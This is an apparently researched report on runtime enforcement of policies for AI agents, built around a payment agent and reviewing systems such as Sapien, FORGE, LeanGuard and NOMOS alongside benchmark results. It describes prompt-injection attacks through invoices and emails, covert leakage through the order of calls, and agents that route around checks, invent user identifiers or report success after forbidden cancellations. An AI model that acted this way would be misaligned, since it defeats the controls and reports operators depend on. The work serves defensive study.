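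For the weekly limit, the function returns 1 if the payment would take the supplier's total above 10,000 euros and no manager has approved it. Otherwise it returns 0. The payment amount comes from s* and the week's total from Σ.

Ordinary access control is the special case that ignores history. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list of permitted actions and 1 if it is not. The result does not depend on P, Σ or the details of the request, so an agent permitted to make payments gets the same result for 40 euros as for 40,000.

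Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same score. An auditor with the stored inputs can then reproduce any decision. A language model that judges another agent's work does not meet this requirement, so they treat its judgment as another step in the trajectory, which a policy can take into account.

When several policies apply, the engine combines their scores:

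combined score = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

One of the paper's example policies scores any external message by the most sensitive data the agent has read. If the company grades its data from 0 to 5 and the agent has read data up to level 3, an external email scores 3/5, or 0.6. Another policy limits the length of a task, and its score is the fraction of permitted steps the agent has taken. An agent that has taken 20 of its 100 permitted steps scores 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.2) = 0.68.

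The engine then compares the result with thresholds the company set. A low score lets the action through, a middling one leads to a warning or a request for approval, and a high one ends the task. Any single score of 1 makes the combined score 1, so an absolute prohibition overrides everything else.

### What the scores measure

The 0.68 is not a probability, because 0.6 and 0.2 are not probabilities. Nobody has found that 60% of outside emails are leaks once an agent has read level 3 data. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the scores in Kyvvu's system indicate how serious a concern is. Calibrating them would require a large collection of trajectories in which people had marked the real violations, and they consider calibration the central open problem of their framework.

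The formula also assumes that violations of different policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The true probability may be only 0.05 if all ten are responding to the same suspicious address, but it is 0.50 if the ten violations never occur together. If a company enters its 0.6 policy twice by mistake, the score rises to 0.84 with no new evidence about the email.

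This matters most for companies with many policies. With a threshold of 0.5 for human approval, fourteen policies that each score an action at 0.05 are enough to hold it, though none would hold it alone. Kaptein and colleagues claim that the combined score does not grow artificially with the number of policies, but they later list this growth among their open problems. They advise companies to run each new policy in a mode that only records its scores before letting it block anything.

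Another difficulty is that they judge a whole task by its final score, which is the combined score at the last step. The company is supposed to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the expected total of these final scores below a risk budget. Suppose an agent sends the email that scored 0.68, because the company's thresholds allow it, and then finishes by writing a note. The policy on outside messages returns 0 for the note, so the final score falls to about 0.2 and no longer reflects the possible leak.

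Conversely, when the engine stops a task, the task keeps the score of the blocked action, so a leak the engine prevented can use up more of the budget than one it let through. The company could avoid both problems by recording the highest score among the actions that ran, or by storing each violation in the governance state.

These problems matter little for strict rules such as the weekly limit, because their scores are 0 or 1 and the formula blocks any action that a rule forbids. Kaptein and colleagues expect most useful policies to be of this kind. The framework is therefore convincing as a list of what a policy needs to take into account, but much less convincing as a way to measure risk. The paper reports no experiments. Khan, like Kaptein, is affiliated with Kyvvu.

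The framework also assumes that agents do not plan around the policies. Kaptein and colleagues think this is reasonable for current agents but fragile, since an agent with a long memory and access to its own scores might learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. OpenAI's experience with a long-running model that kept looking for ways past its restrictions makes the assumption seem weaker still.

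### Three payments in three sessions

A system that checks each session separately will fail to enforce the weekly limit. Suppose the agent starts a new session each morning and pays the same supplier 4,000 euros on Monday, Wednesday and Friday.

| Session | Payment | Total within the session | Total for the week | Check on the session | Check on the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Allows | Allows |
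| Wednesday | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | Allows | Allows |
| Friday | 4,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 | Allows | Holds for approval |

The session check works correctly each time, but the supplier still receives 12,000 euros. To catch the third payment, the gateway has to store the supplier's total across sessions.

Besides the total, the gateway needs a record of which payments a manager has approved, which are still being processed, and when the week begins. If the week runs from Monday to Sunday, a supplier can receive 10,000 euros on Sunday and another 10,000 on Monday. A limit on any seven consecutive days would prevent this, but the gateway would then have to store the date and amount of each recent payment instead of a single sum.

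Only the gateway should write these records, using its own decisions and the bank's answers, because a forged invoice could corrupt a total kept in the agent's notes. The agent also shouldn't be able to create suppliers, since a new supplier starts the week with a total of zero. Finance staff will sometimes need to correct an error or enter a refund, and the gateway should log who made each change.

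Simultaneous sessions can together exceed a payment limit even when the records are accurate. Suppose the supplier has received 4,000 euros by Wednesday, when two sessions each propose another 4,000 at the same moment. Each check reads a total of 4,000, adds its own payment to get 8,000, and allows it, so the supplier receives 12,000 in total.

The remedy is to reserve the money at approval, as with two payments in a single turn. The gateway must finish adding the first payment to the total before it reads the total for the second. It then holds the second payment. If the bank rejects the first payment, the gateway subtracts it from the total. If the gateway gets no answer from the bank, the amount has to stay in the total until someone finds out whether the payment went through.

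Kyvvu's engine instead has only "eventual consistency" for its shared state, according to Kaptein and colleagues, which means that an update may take a while to reach every part of the system. They accept that the engine may miss violations when many agents act at once. That may be tolerable for a rule about which departments can share data, but two payments can easily arrive within the delay. Strict consistency makes some requests wait for others, but this matters little here because only payments to the same supplier have to queue.

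### Patterns over sequences of calls

A running total is enough to enforce the weekly limit, but other rules concern the order of an agent's actions and the data that passes between them. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system from Google that writes such rules as patterns. Each pattern defines the acceptable sequences of tool calls for one task.

Suppose an employee tells the agent to pay the latest invoice from Hansen Paper. A Sapien policy could require the agent to read the list of invoices first, and then allow one payment, to Hansen Paper, for an amount on that list. A simple list of permitted tools would have to include the payment tool, so it would not stop the agent from paying before reading the invoices, paying somebody else or making up an amount.

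A language model writes the policy from the employee's request and the tool descriptions before the agent opens any invoice, so instructions hidden in an invoice cannot influence the policy. Sapien then compiles the pattern into a state machine, which tracks the agent's progress and the results of earlier calls, and blocks any call that does not fit. When a task has independent parts, the pattern can let the agent alternate between them while keeping the steps of each part in order.

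Sometimes the request doesn't contain enough information for a complete policy. If the employee writes "do the jobs on my list", Sapien first permits the agent only to fetch the list, then generates the rest of the policy from its contents. This is sensible if the employee controls the list, but a request to follow the instructions on an invoice would in effect let the supplier write the policy.

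To test Sapien, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent and checked whether the policy still allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a public set of office tasks and attacks, the policies ruled out 93% to 95% of 949 attacks, depending on the model that wrote them. On longer tasks from the Toolathlon collection, they ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for a list of permitted tools. Agents completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one. The test is demanding because it doesn't count an agent's own resistance to attack, but it assumes that nobody has tampered with the model that writes the policies.

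Sapien would not enforce the weekly limit by itself, because each policy governs a single task and Friday's policy has no record of Monday's payment. The company would still need the gateway's running total. Like Schneider's monitors, Sapien can't make an agent finish its work. If a malicious invoice causes the agent to stop, Sapien has no forbidden call to refuse. A hijacked agent could also leak a little information through the timing or order of permitted calls, for example by paying two invoices in one order to mean "yes" and in the other to mean "no".

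### Rules about where data came from

The rule about customer data depends more on what went into an email than on the order of the calls. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) present FORGE, which records how information may have travelled between messages, tool calls and results. It stores each message, call and result as a point in a graph and links two points wherever one may have influenced the other. The links can run between agents, so the graph can cover a whole team.

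FORGE policies are written in Datalog, a database query language. The main example denies any action that sends something outside the company and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Two further rules pass the labels "untrusted" and "sensitive" along every link. Suppose one agent reads a supplier's invoice and a customer file, a second summarises them, and a third proposes to email the summary to an outside address. The email inherits both labels through the summary, so FORGE blocks it even though the third agent never opened either document.

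Like Tether, FORGE can't determine which data influenced a result, so it links each model output to every message in that model's history. Once the accounts agent has read one untrusted invoice and one customer record, every later email in that conversation carries both labels.

When Palumbo and colleagues tested a policy that propagated labels in this cautious, general way on AgentDojo, the agent completed only 33% of ordinary tasks. They then wrote a more specific policy, which checks whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from. This policy cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83.7% to 62.5%, a drop of about a quarter, which a company would notice.

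The results were better in a system of five agents that looked up drug information. A rule required agents to get a supervisor's approval for the current session before querying a US Food and Drug Administration database. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials. With FORGE, they made none and still reached the correct answer in every trial. The rule left a permitted route to the same result, so after each refusal the agent asked for approval and tried again.

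FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through it and the graph accurately describes the events and links that the policy uses. The weekly limit is also awkward to express in Datalog, which has no built-in notion of time, so policy writers have to track dates by hand. Monday's payment may also have had no influence on Friday's, in which case it is not part of the chain of events that led to Friday's payment. The limit depends only on the total of the two payments, which a counter in the payment gateway can track more simply.

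### Rules that resist formal statement

Suppose the company now also lets its agent answer customers, and instructs it to act in the customer's interest. No pattern or Datalog rule expresses this instruction, because the best course for a customer depends on what they want, what alternatives the company could have offered, and sometimes how things turn out months later. If the agent sells a customer an expensive service contract, its tool calls can be the same whether the contract serves the customer well or badly.

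The company can replace the instruction with narrower rules. Palumbo and colleagues wrote one that forbids a simulated airline's agent from adding luggage to a booking unless the customer asked for it. Other rules might forbid charging more than the quoted price, or require the agent to mention a cheaper contract before selling a more expensive one. A gateway can enforce all of these if it has the right facts. But an agent can follow them all and still give poor advice, and it will occasionally have to break one to advise the customer well.

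Even narrow rules can be mistranslated into code. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to turn written instructions into Datalog, and warn that it may omit a condition or invent one. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement. The terms in a rule also need careful definition. Schneider points out that a ban on sending messages works only if the definition of "send" covers every way of sending one. For the accounts agent, that would include the free-text field on a bank transfer, which a supplier can read.

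A language model can judge some of what remains. Sapien lets a policy ask the model a yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The model sees only the two texts, and its answer can only restrict the agent further, because the fixed parts of the policy still apply. Even if an attacker deceives the model, the agent can't send the email to a different address. This works only for narrow questions, which excludes ones like "is this in the customer's interest?"

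On both sets of tasks, more than 80% of the attacks that got past Sapien depended on meaning, which fixed rules cannot check. Usually the agent made a permitted call with harmful content. One goal that Tiffany and colleagues wrote for their attacker was to turn a job candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire, in a summary that the agent was supposed to write anyway. A gateway can make sure that the agent writes one summary, to the right file, after reading the interview notes, but someone has to compare the summary with the notes to find out whether it is honest.

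## What tests of runtime enforcement have found

Researchers test runtime enforcement by giving an agent the same tasks with and without the checks, then comparing how much harm it does and how much work it finishes. In these tests, well-built checks stop nearly everything their rules forbid, but how much ordinary work they also stop varies widely. Some of the rules are wrong in ways that the main figures don't show.

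### How the tests work

Many tests simulate customer service. In τ²-bench, a widely used set of such tasks, the agent works for an airline, a shop or a telephone company. It receives the company's policy in ordinary language and talks to a customer played by another language model. The agent's tools read and change a database, and a scoring program compares the final database with the correct one. Some of the airline's tools accept any well-formed request, so an agent that violates the policy by cancelling a ticket gets no error message and may report success.

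Other tests add hostile instructions, either in the request itself (a direct attack) or in something the agent reads while it works, such as an email or a bill (an indirect attack). DTap, like AgentDojo, combines attacks with ordinary tasks, so researchers can measure how much useful work a check prevents.

| Measure | What researchers count | Example from the accounts department |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions | Tool calls that break the policy and take effect | A payment above the weekly limit goes out without approval |
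| Attack success | Runs in which the attacker reaches the goal | A stranger receives the customer list |
| Task success | Runs that end with the right result | The supplier receives the right amount |
| False refusals | Permitted actions that the check blocks | The gateway stops a payment that is within the limit |
| Added delay | Extra time per action or per task | A supplier waits while someone checks the invoice |

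An agent that does nothing breaks no rules, so low figures for forbidden actions and attack success mean little without the share of tasks the agent completed. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) points out that an agent can still fail a task after a check allows a permitted action, so counting false refusals isn't enough either.

### Fewer forbidden actions, and sometimes more finished tasks

Two systems from 2025 came before most of this work. AgentSpec, by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, lets developers write rules that each consist of a trigger, a condition and a response. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues, restricts which tools an agent may call and with what inputs. Later researchers have tried to prove that a checker applies its rules correctly and to remove the need to write the rules by hand.

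*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores its policies in Lean, the language also used for Tether's proofs. The system allows a call only if a rule permits it, the call meets every requirement that applies, no rule forbids it, and no check fails for lack of data. The team proved that these decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. They drafted 45 rules from the policies in τ²-bench with the help of a language model, then corrected them by hand.

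The researchers ran 278 tasks with each of five open Qwen models, which had 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Without LeanGuard, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed the database, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with LeanGuard they made none. The true number of unguarded violations may be much higher, because the researchers could not check from the recordings whether a customer had confirmed a change. In the guarded runs, LeanGuard stopped 338 changes that lacked confirmation.

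LeanGuard had zero violations because it carries out only the calls that its policy allows, and Sankar and colleagues counted violations of that same policy. They acknowledge that the result holds "by construction". The test confirms that the software worked as intended in whole conversations, but it can't show whether the policy's rules are right.

LeanGuard slightly reduced the share of tasks the agents completed, from 72.7% to 68.9%. When each refusal also named the broken rule and suggested a remedy, they completed 70.9%, and the remaining difference from 72.7% could be due to chance. Even with these hints, the agents met the missing requirement and repeated the call for only 9.1% of refused actions, compared with 5.5% without hints. Some refused actions didn't need another attempt, because the policy prohibited them entirely or the agent had already carried them out.

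Checks can also raise task success. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, added four short checks to the airline tasks. Before the agent changes the database, each check compares the proposed call with the current records. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, succeeded in 29.6% of 250 runs without the checks and 42.0% with them. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

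The checks help the agent succeed because of how the benchmark scores a run. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, and the task has failed from then on. In 78% of the failures that Reddy and colleagues observed, the database was wrong and no tool had reported an error. If a check blocks the cancellation, the agent can still complete the task. The agent succeeded in 31 more runs with the checks than without them, and 25 of those came from the 26 tasks, out of 50, in which a check blocked something.

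Most of the benefit came from one check, which blocked 161 cancellations, none of which was part of the correct solution to its task. The baggage check blocked 42 changes, but 40 of them were part of the correct solution. A fixed rule produces the same result every time, even when that result is wrong, so a company has to audit each rule separately.

The checks also helped little where the tools already enforced the policy. In eight retail tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 40 to 37 out of 64, largely because a coding mistake blocked requests that the agent had already corrected. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five runs. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that test had only five runs per task and was not repeated. The researchers also tested their checks on the same tasks throughout and did not try stating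 the rules more forcefully in the prompt.

For the accounts agent, a check is most useful in front of a tool that accepts anything, such as a bank that carries out every valid payment order. An accounting program that already rejects duplicate invoices does not need a second check for them.

A check also needs the right facts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 conversations from the airline and retail tasks, with various combinations of safeguards before each database change. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations, and none of the combinations reduced this rate significantly. In the conversations that Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence they relied on left out the order's status and the customer's authentication. A payment gateway without access to the supplier register would fail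 in a similar way.

### Rules drafted by a language model

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), who work at a company called Corners, tried to automate the writing of rules. Their program has a language model draft rules from each sentence of a policy five times. Ordinary software then tests whether each draft can work with the existing tools, and the program keeps the rules that most of the attempts agree on.

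Many draft rules could not function. An instruction to identify the customer first became a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done so, including the two tools for looking customers up. Another draft required the customer's consent before the agent could check a flight's status. NOMOS repaired or rejected 37% of the airline drafts and 13% of the retail drafts because of such faults. When Yu and colleagues switched off the software tests for a separate set of drafts, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. A larger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

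AgentSpec's developers had also tried rules written by a language model. Yu and colleagues report that, for agents that control physical devices, these rules had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%. Few of their alarms were false, but they missed more than a quarter of the cases they should have caught.

A rule can pass every software test and still have the wrong meaning. The telephone company's policy tells the agent to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment. An early version of NOMOS instead banned payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the policy allows them. The researchers caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended well. The accounts department could likewise replay a new rule over last year's payments before turning it on.

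In live tests, a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model worked under the finished rules. Yu and colleagues counted violations using a separate set of rules they had written by hand, so their result is less circular than LeanGuard's finding of zero. The share of database changes that broke the hand-written rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the shop.

The airline figure could mislead, because the guarded agent made only a third as many changes. A better measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task without breaking any of the hand-written rules. With NOMOS, that share rose from 32.4% to 47.6% for the airline and from 41.0% to 47.8% for the shop. The shop's task success rate, counting runs with violations, fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, but 52 of the 239 successful runs without NOMOS had included a violation.

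Each check took about three millionths of a second. Yu and colleagues also tried using a language model as the checker, which made conversations 74% longer with no significant difference in task success. *AgentPolicyForge* tested three language models as outside guards, and they let through between 10% and 17% of violations.

### The price of stopping hostile instructions

LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks on DTap from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agents permission to read records but not to change them, which would prevent an accounts agent from paying invoices.

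The telecom results are more informative, because the ordinary tasks rarely require the agent to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while task success stayed at about 75%. This is good evidence that the check does not interfere with reading, but little evidence of how it would affect an agent whose job is to make changes.

Yu and colleagues tested NOMOS on AgentDojo with permission to make changes. The cost depended heavily on the type of work.

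| Test | Attack success, without and with checks | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with checks |
|---|---|---|
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| NOMOS, travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| NOMOS, office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| NOMOS, team messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| LeanGuard, telecom (direct attacks) | 55.1% → 2.4% | 75.1% → 75.3% |
| LeanGuard, all seven fields (direct attacks) | 57.9% → 5.9% | 53.1% → 12.5% |

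Most NOMOS rules check whether the user named the person, account or web address that the agent is about to act on. An attacker's account number usually fails this check, but so does anything the agent legitimately finds by reading. The messaging tasks depend on information found this way.

One banking task closely resembles the accounts agent's work. The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appears only in the bill, so NOMOS refuses the payment. A company could avoid most such refusals by keeping a register of suppliers and having the gateway take account numbers from it, though someone would still have to approve each new supplier.

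The banking result of zero also has limits. It covers 288 runs, two passes through 144 combinations of task and attack. Those combinations were not independent, because the attackers had only nine goals. Even if they had been, the rule of three would put the upper bound on attack success at about 2%. In 8 runs, the agent made an unwanted payment to someone the user had paid before, but the policy allows such payments and the benchmark did not count them as successful attacks. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and they revised the banking policy after seeing how it affected ordinary tasks.

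Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on the same banking tasks. Attack success fell from 46.5% to 5.6%, and the agent completed 62.5% of ordinary tasks. In the public version of Progent, a language model writes a new policy for each request, and a request to pay a bill often does not specify which account should receive the money. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent's developers report no successful attacks with hand-written policies, but the public code does not include those policies. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, so an independent repeat would be useful.

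Neither system can stop harm that requires no tool call. In all 289 attacks that succeeded against LeanGuard, the agent changed nothing in the database but wrote something harmful, such as a false bill amount or a misleading diagnosis. Among customer-service and travel attacks of this kind, the success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. The accounts agent could give a supplier false information about an overdue payment without breaking any payment rule.

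### False alarms on recorded runs

Testing on recorded runs takes fewer resources than testing with a live agent. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) passed recorded runs from existing benchmarks through MonPoly, a program that checks records of events against rules about their order and timing. They used five general rules, each requiring approval before a type of risky action, such as deleting something, sending money or sharing data.

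The rules flagged 70.1% of the 1,931 AgentDojo attacks that had succeeded against GPT-4o. They also flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks from STAC, a collection of multi-step attacks, and 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%).

That false-alarm rate is far too high for automatic blocking. If the accounts agent handled 10,000 tasks a day and ten were successful attacks, staff would receive seven real alarms and about 2,900 false ones at these rates. Kekatos and colleagues recommend the general rules only for choosing cases for a person to review.

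The timing of the alarms also limits their value. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call. In another 17.7%, it came only with that call. A gateway that checks each call before it takes effect could still block the call at that point, but a person reading the log afterwards could not.

The false alarms come mainly from missing information. Users in AgentDojo send only one message, at the start, so they have no opportunity to approve anything later. None of the 6,899 runs contains an approval, so a rule that requires approval before a payment raises an alarm on every payment. A list of risky action names would have performed equally well. The recordings also lack clock times, so they can't be used to test rules such as the weekly limit.

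More specific rules did better where the recordings allowed them. In banking, Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general rule about payments with one that raises an alarm only if the recipient is missing from the account's earlier records. Alarms on harmless runs fell from 11 of 25 to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. They also found that such a rule should count only records the agent itself looked up, because an outsider may have written other text in the history.

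This study measured alarms raised on recorded agent runs, so it does not show whether enforcement would have prevented attacks. Because a recorded agent cannot respond to a refusal, the figures omit tasks it would have completed by asking for approval and attacks it would have completed by another route.

### The written policy and its intent

A checker like LeanGuard can guarantee that no agent will break the policy as its developers encoded it, but the company cares whether the agent does what the policy's writers wanted. These studies give several examples where the two differ.

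If a customer says "yes" to a list of three changes, NOMOS counts this as consent to one change and requires the agent to ask again before the next. Many people would read it as consent to all three. On that looser reading, the unguarded airline agent's violation rate is 36.8% instead of 66.3%, and the shop's improvement in tasks completed without a violation nearly disappears. Almost half of the airline agent's measured violation rate therefore depends on the interpretation of one requirement. The accounts department would face the same question if a manager approved an invoice and the supplier asked for payment in two instalments.

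The airline's policy also bars passengers from modifying basic economy flights, but a separate clause lets them change to a better cabin on the same flights. The NOMOS rule refuses both kinds of change. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules contain the same error, so the two sets agreed on all 228 refusals compared. Agreement between two sets of rules is therefore weak evidence that either is right, particularly if the same people are responsible for both.

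A language model can provide a second opinion, but not a reliable one. Yu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge 160 actions that they had already classified with hand-written rules, and its judgments differed from the rules' classifications on roughly half. In one round, the two differed on 77 actions. Checking the records showed that the model had its facts wrong in 30 of these cases. Another 43 were differences of interpretation, in 3 the rules had missed a real violation, and 1 remained unresolved.

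Sankar and colleagues found something similar. Their judging model flagged problems in 6.5% of the guarded runs, even though LeanGuard had approved every call. Some of these flags were mistaken. For instance, the model flagged 18 activations of roaming because it lacked the record that the customer's phone was abroad. Others exposed real gaps, such as the lack of a rule to enforce the requirement that the agent not hand customers over to a human too early.

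Judging models can also approve violations. In Im's study, two people confirmed that 11 conversations contained a forbidden change to the database. The main judging model approved 10 or 11 of them, depending on what information it received, and a stronger model approved 6. The conversations often ended politely, which may have made the errors easy to overlook.

The best available benchmark is probably a set of cases that people have labelled without seeing the rules. Im had two people independently label 120 conversations, judging separately whether the agent completed the task, followed the policy and was right to change the database. The finance director could do something similar with a few hundred old payments. The set should include unusual but proper payments, such as a first payment to a new supplier, because false refusals can't be detected with violations alone.

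### What the benchmarks leave out

The weekly payment limit would be hard to test on any of these benchmarks because each task is a short, separate job. In the LeanGuard tests, a customer-service run could last at most 240 steps or two hours. None of these studies followed an agent through many sessions, so they give no evidence about whether a stored total stays correct for months, whether an agent's notes gradually become inaccurate, or whether staff start working around a strict rule.

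The tools also stayed the same within each experiment. Yu and colleagues discovered by accident that a rule can fail without any error report when its field names don't match the tool's. One of their rules checked a field called "recipient", but the email tool named it "recipients", so the rule never blocked an email. They added a test for such mismatches, which runs when NOMOS creates the rules. If a software supplier later renamed a field, the same silent failure could return unless the company ran the test again.

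Most of the live tests used small or mid-sized models. The main exception, a test with GPT-5.2, was not repeated. A more capable agent might recover from refusals more often and so lose less work, but it might also be better at finding another way to do what the check blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that invented user identifiers to get past an authentication check, or found other unsafe routes after a refusal. It therefore questions whether blocking individual unsafe actions is enough.

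Nearly all the benchmarks place the check at the tool call, which assumes that every action passes through that check. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules through the operating system, and it includes tests designed to evade checks at the tool call. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three more common kinds of check detected between 34% and 40%. Its developers designed the tests to expose the weakness their system addresses, so the gap may differ in ordinary work. The result still gives a company reason to run separate tests for an agent that can run programs and one that can only call a payment function.

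Finally, no real employee approved anything in these studies. In the customer-service tests of LeanGuard, a language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes recorded consent incorrectly. In recordings from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Kekatos and colleagues found that the simulated customer had given explicit permission before a change in 52.5% of 1,980 conversations. But a simulated customer faces no backlog of requests or pressure from a supplier, so these tests cannot measure how often a busy manager would approve a forged invoice.

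## How continuous assurance keeps a safety claim current

The accounts agent runs for months, far longer than any enforcement test. In October the finance director wants to know whether the weekly limit has held since March, and whether it will still hold under a new model.

Continuous assurance can keep a safety claim up to date, provided the company writes down the events that would make it withdraw the claim, along with the claim itself, its assumptions and its evidence.

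### What would withdraw the claim

The conditions for withdrawal separate continuous assurance from logging, dashboards and frequent audits.

Nobody has to act on a log or dashboard unless the company has decided beforehand which values count against which claim. The company may also be tracking the wrong figures. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) points out that a model's performance can decline as its data change while processor and memory use look normal.

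Repeated audits produce findings that each describe the agent on one date. Suppose auditors visit in June and September, and the agent gets a new model on 2 July. The auditors will test the new model in September, but until then nobody is responsible for saying that the June finding no longer covers the agent. Under continuous assurance, the team would mark that finding as doubtful on 2 July, even if new tests took until August.

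So "continuous" doesn't mean that someone measures everything all the time. Some evidence needs renewing every night, and some only after a particular change.

It matters how quickly someone notices that a safety claim has lost its support. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) recommends that organisations track the assumptions behind an agent's work and invalidate them when things change, and proposes "invalidation latency" as a measure of how well they do it. If the accounts agent handles 10,000 tasks a day and gets a new model on Monday morning, but the assurance team doesn't hear of it until Thursday morning, the agent has done 30,000 tasks under an unsupported claim. With quarterly audits alone, the delay could be three months.

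### Accounting, federal computers and aircraft

Accountants had a version of this by the late 1980s, when large companies began to keep records only on computers. According to *Continuous Auditing* (2018), Groomer and Murthy described in 1989 how a database could capture information for auditors continuously. In 1991 Vasarhelyi and Halper, in *The Continuous Audit of Online Systems*, described a system AT&T Bell Laboratories had developed for the company's internal auditors. It copied key figures from large, paperless systems to a workstation, compared them daily with what the auditors expected, and flagged anomalies for the auditors, who decided what to investigate. At first the system only took measurements, with little effect on the software under audit. A later phase would monitor that software from inside, which would reveal more but also interfere with it.

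The practice spread, at least in name. *Putting Continuous Auditing Theory into Practice* (2018) cites a 2006 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey in which half of the responding firms used some sort of continuous auditing, which could include very modest efforts.

US federal agencies took up a similar idea for computer security. They had typically approved an information system for about three years at a time. In 2011 NIST published SP 800-137, a guide to continuous monitoring, under which agencies keep checking whether their security controls work and follow new vulnerabilities and threats. "Continuous" here means often enough to support decisions about risk. Each agency chooses how often to assess each control, checking more often when the control changes often or the system's failure would do more harm. An authorising official, the senior manager who accepts the risk of running the system, uses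 the results to decide whether to let it continue, demand repairs or withdraw its authorisation.

The third source is safety engineering. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed that the safety case should change during a system's working life. Engineers identify the uncertain parts of the argument, monitor operational data that bear on them, analyse whether the argument still holds, and respond by changing the argument or the system. They measure whatever would test a design assumption, so the interval between measurements depends on the assumption. The paper illustrates the approach with an aviation example and doesn't report a trial.

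Bell Laboratories measured business data, but the auditor still had to reason from an odd figure to a conclusion about the company's books. NIST connected the measurements to a named official's decision. The dynamic safety case recorded the reasoning from evidence to conclusions, so an engineer who learns that an assumption has failed can look up which conclusions no longer hold.

A safety argument for an agent may need frequent updates because the agent can change, so an argument that was sound in March may not apply in October. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023), a talk from NASA's Ames Research Center, summarises the older view, held by traditional safety engineers, that an argument should not be updated often because needing to change it in operation means it was invalid from the start. That standard is reasonable for an aircraft part that stays the same for decades.

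Still, the objection is right that if a team rewrites its argument whenever evidence contradicts it, no evidence can count against the system. The team should therefore set its thresholds before it sees the data, and keep the old versions of the argument so that others can see how much the claim has weakened.

### Setting up a claim about payments

The company wants to claim that the agent makes no payment above the limit without approval. The assurance team can finish the first four steps of the cycle before anything changes.

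1. **State the claim.** The team writes: "In any week, no supplier receives more than 10,000 euros through the accounts agent unless a manager has approved the payment that takes the total over the limit." The wording leaves out payments that clerks make by hand. It also says "supplier", meaning a firm, and a firm may have several entries in the supplier register.
2. **List the assumptions.** Every payment by the agent goes through the gateway. The gateway adds up correctly. Each supplier has one record. The agent waits when the gateway holds a payment. Managers read an invoice before they approve it.
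3. **Attach the evidence.** Each item carries the date on which someone gathered it and the configuration it came from.
4. **Set indicators and thresholds.** The team decides which figures to watch and what it will do at which value.

The third step might produce a list like this one:

| Evidence | Date and configuration | Assumption it supports | What ends its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the gateway's code | March, gateway version 2.1 | The gateway adds up correctly | Any change to the code |
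| List of bank credentials, and attempts to reach the bank from the agent's sandbox | March, old model, network settings of that date | The agent has no other route to the bank | A new key or tool, new network settings, a more capable model |
| 50 simulated weeks with totals near the limit | March, old model and harness | The agent waits for approval | A new model, prompt or harness |
| Comparison of the payment log with bank statements | Every night, on whatever is running | Every payment went through the gateway | A missed night |
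| Check of 20 approvals against their invoices | September, current managers | Managers read invoices before approving | A month without a check, or a jump in requests |

No item supports the assumption that each supplier has one record. An auditor reading the list would notice the gap. The team would too if it compared the assumptions with the table line by line, but teams under pressure often skip that check.

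The indicators need different thresholds. A single unapproved total above 10,000 euros on the bank's statements disproves the claim, so the threshold is one and the team withdraws the claim at once. A clerk might have made a payment that appears on the statements but not in the log, so the team has one working day to explain it before reopening the claim.

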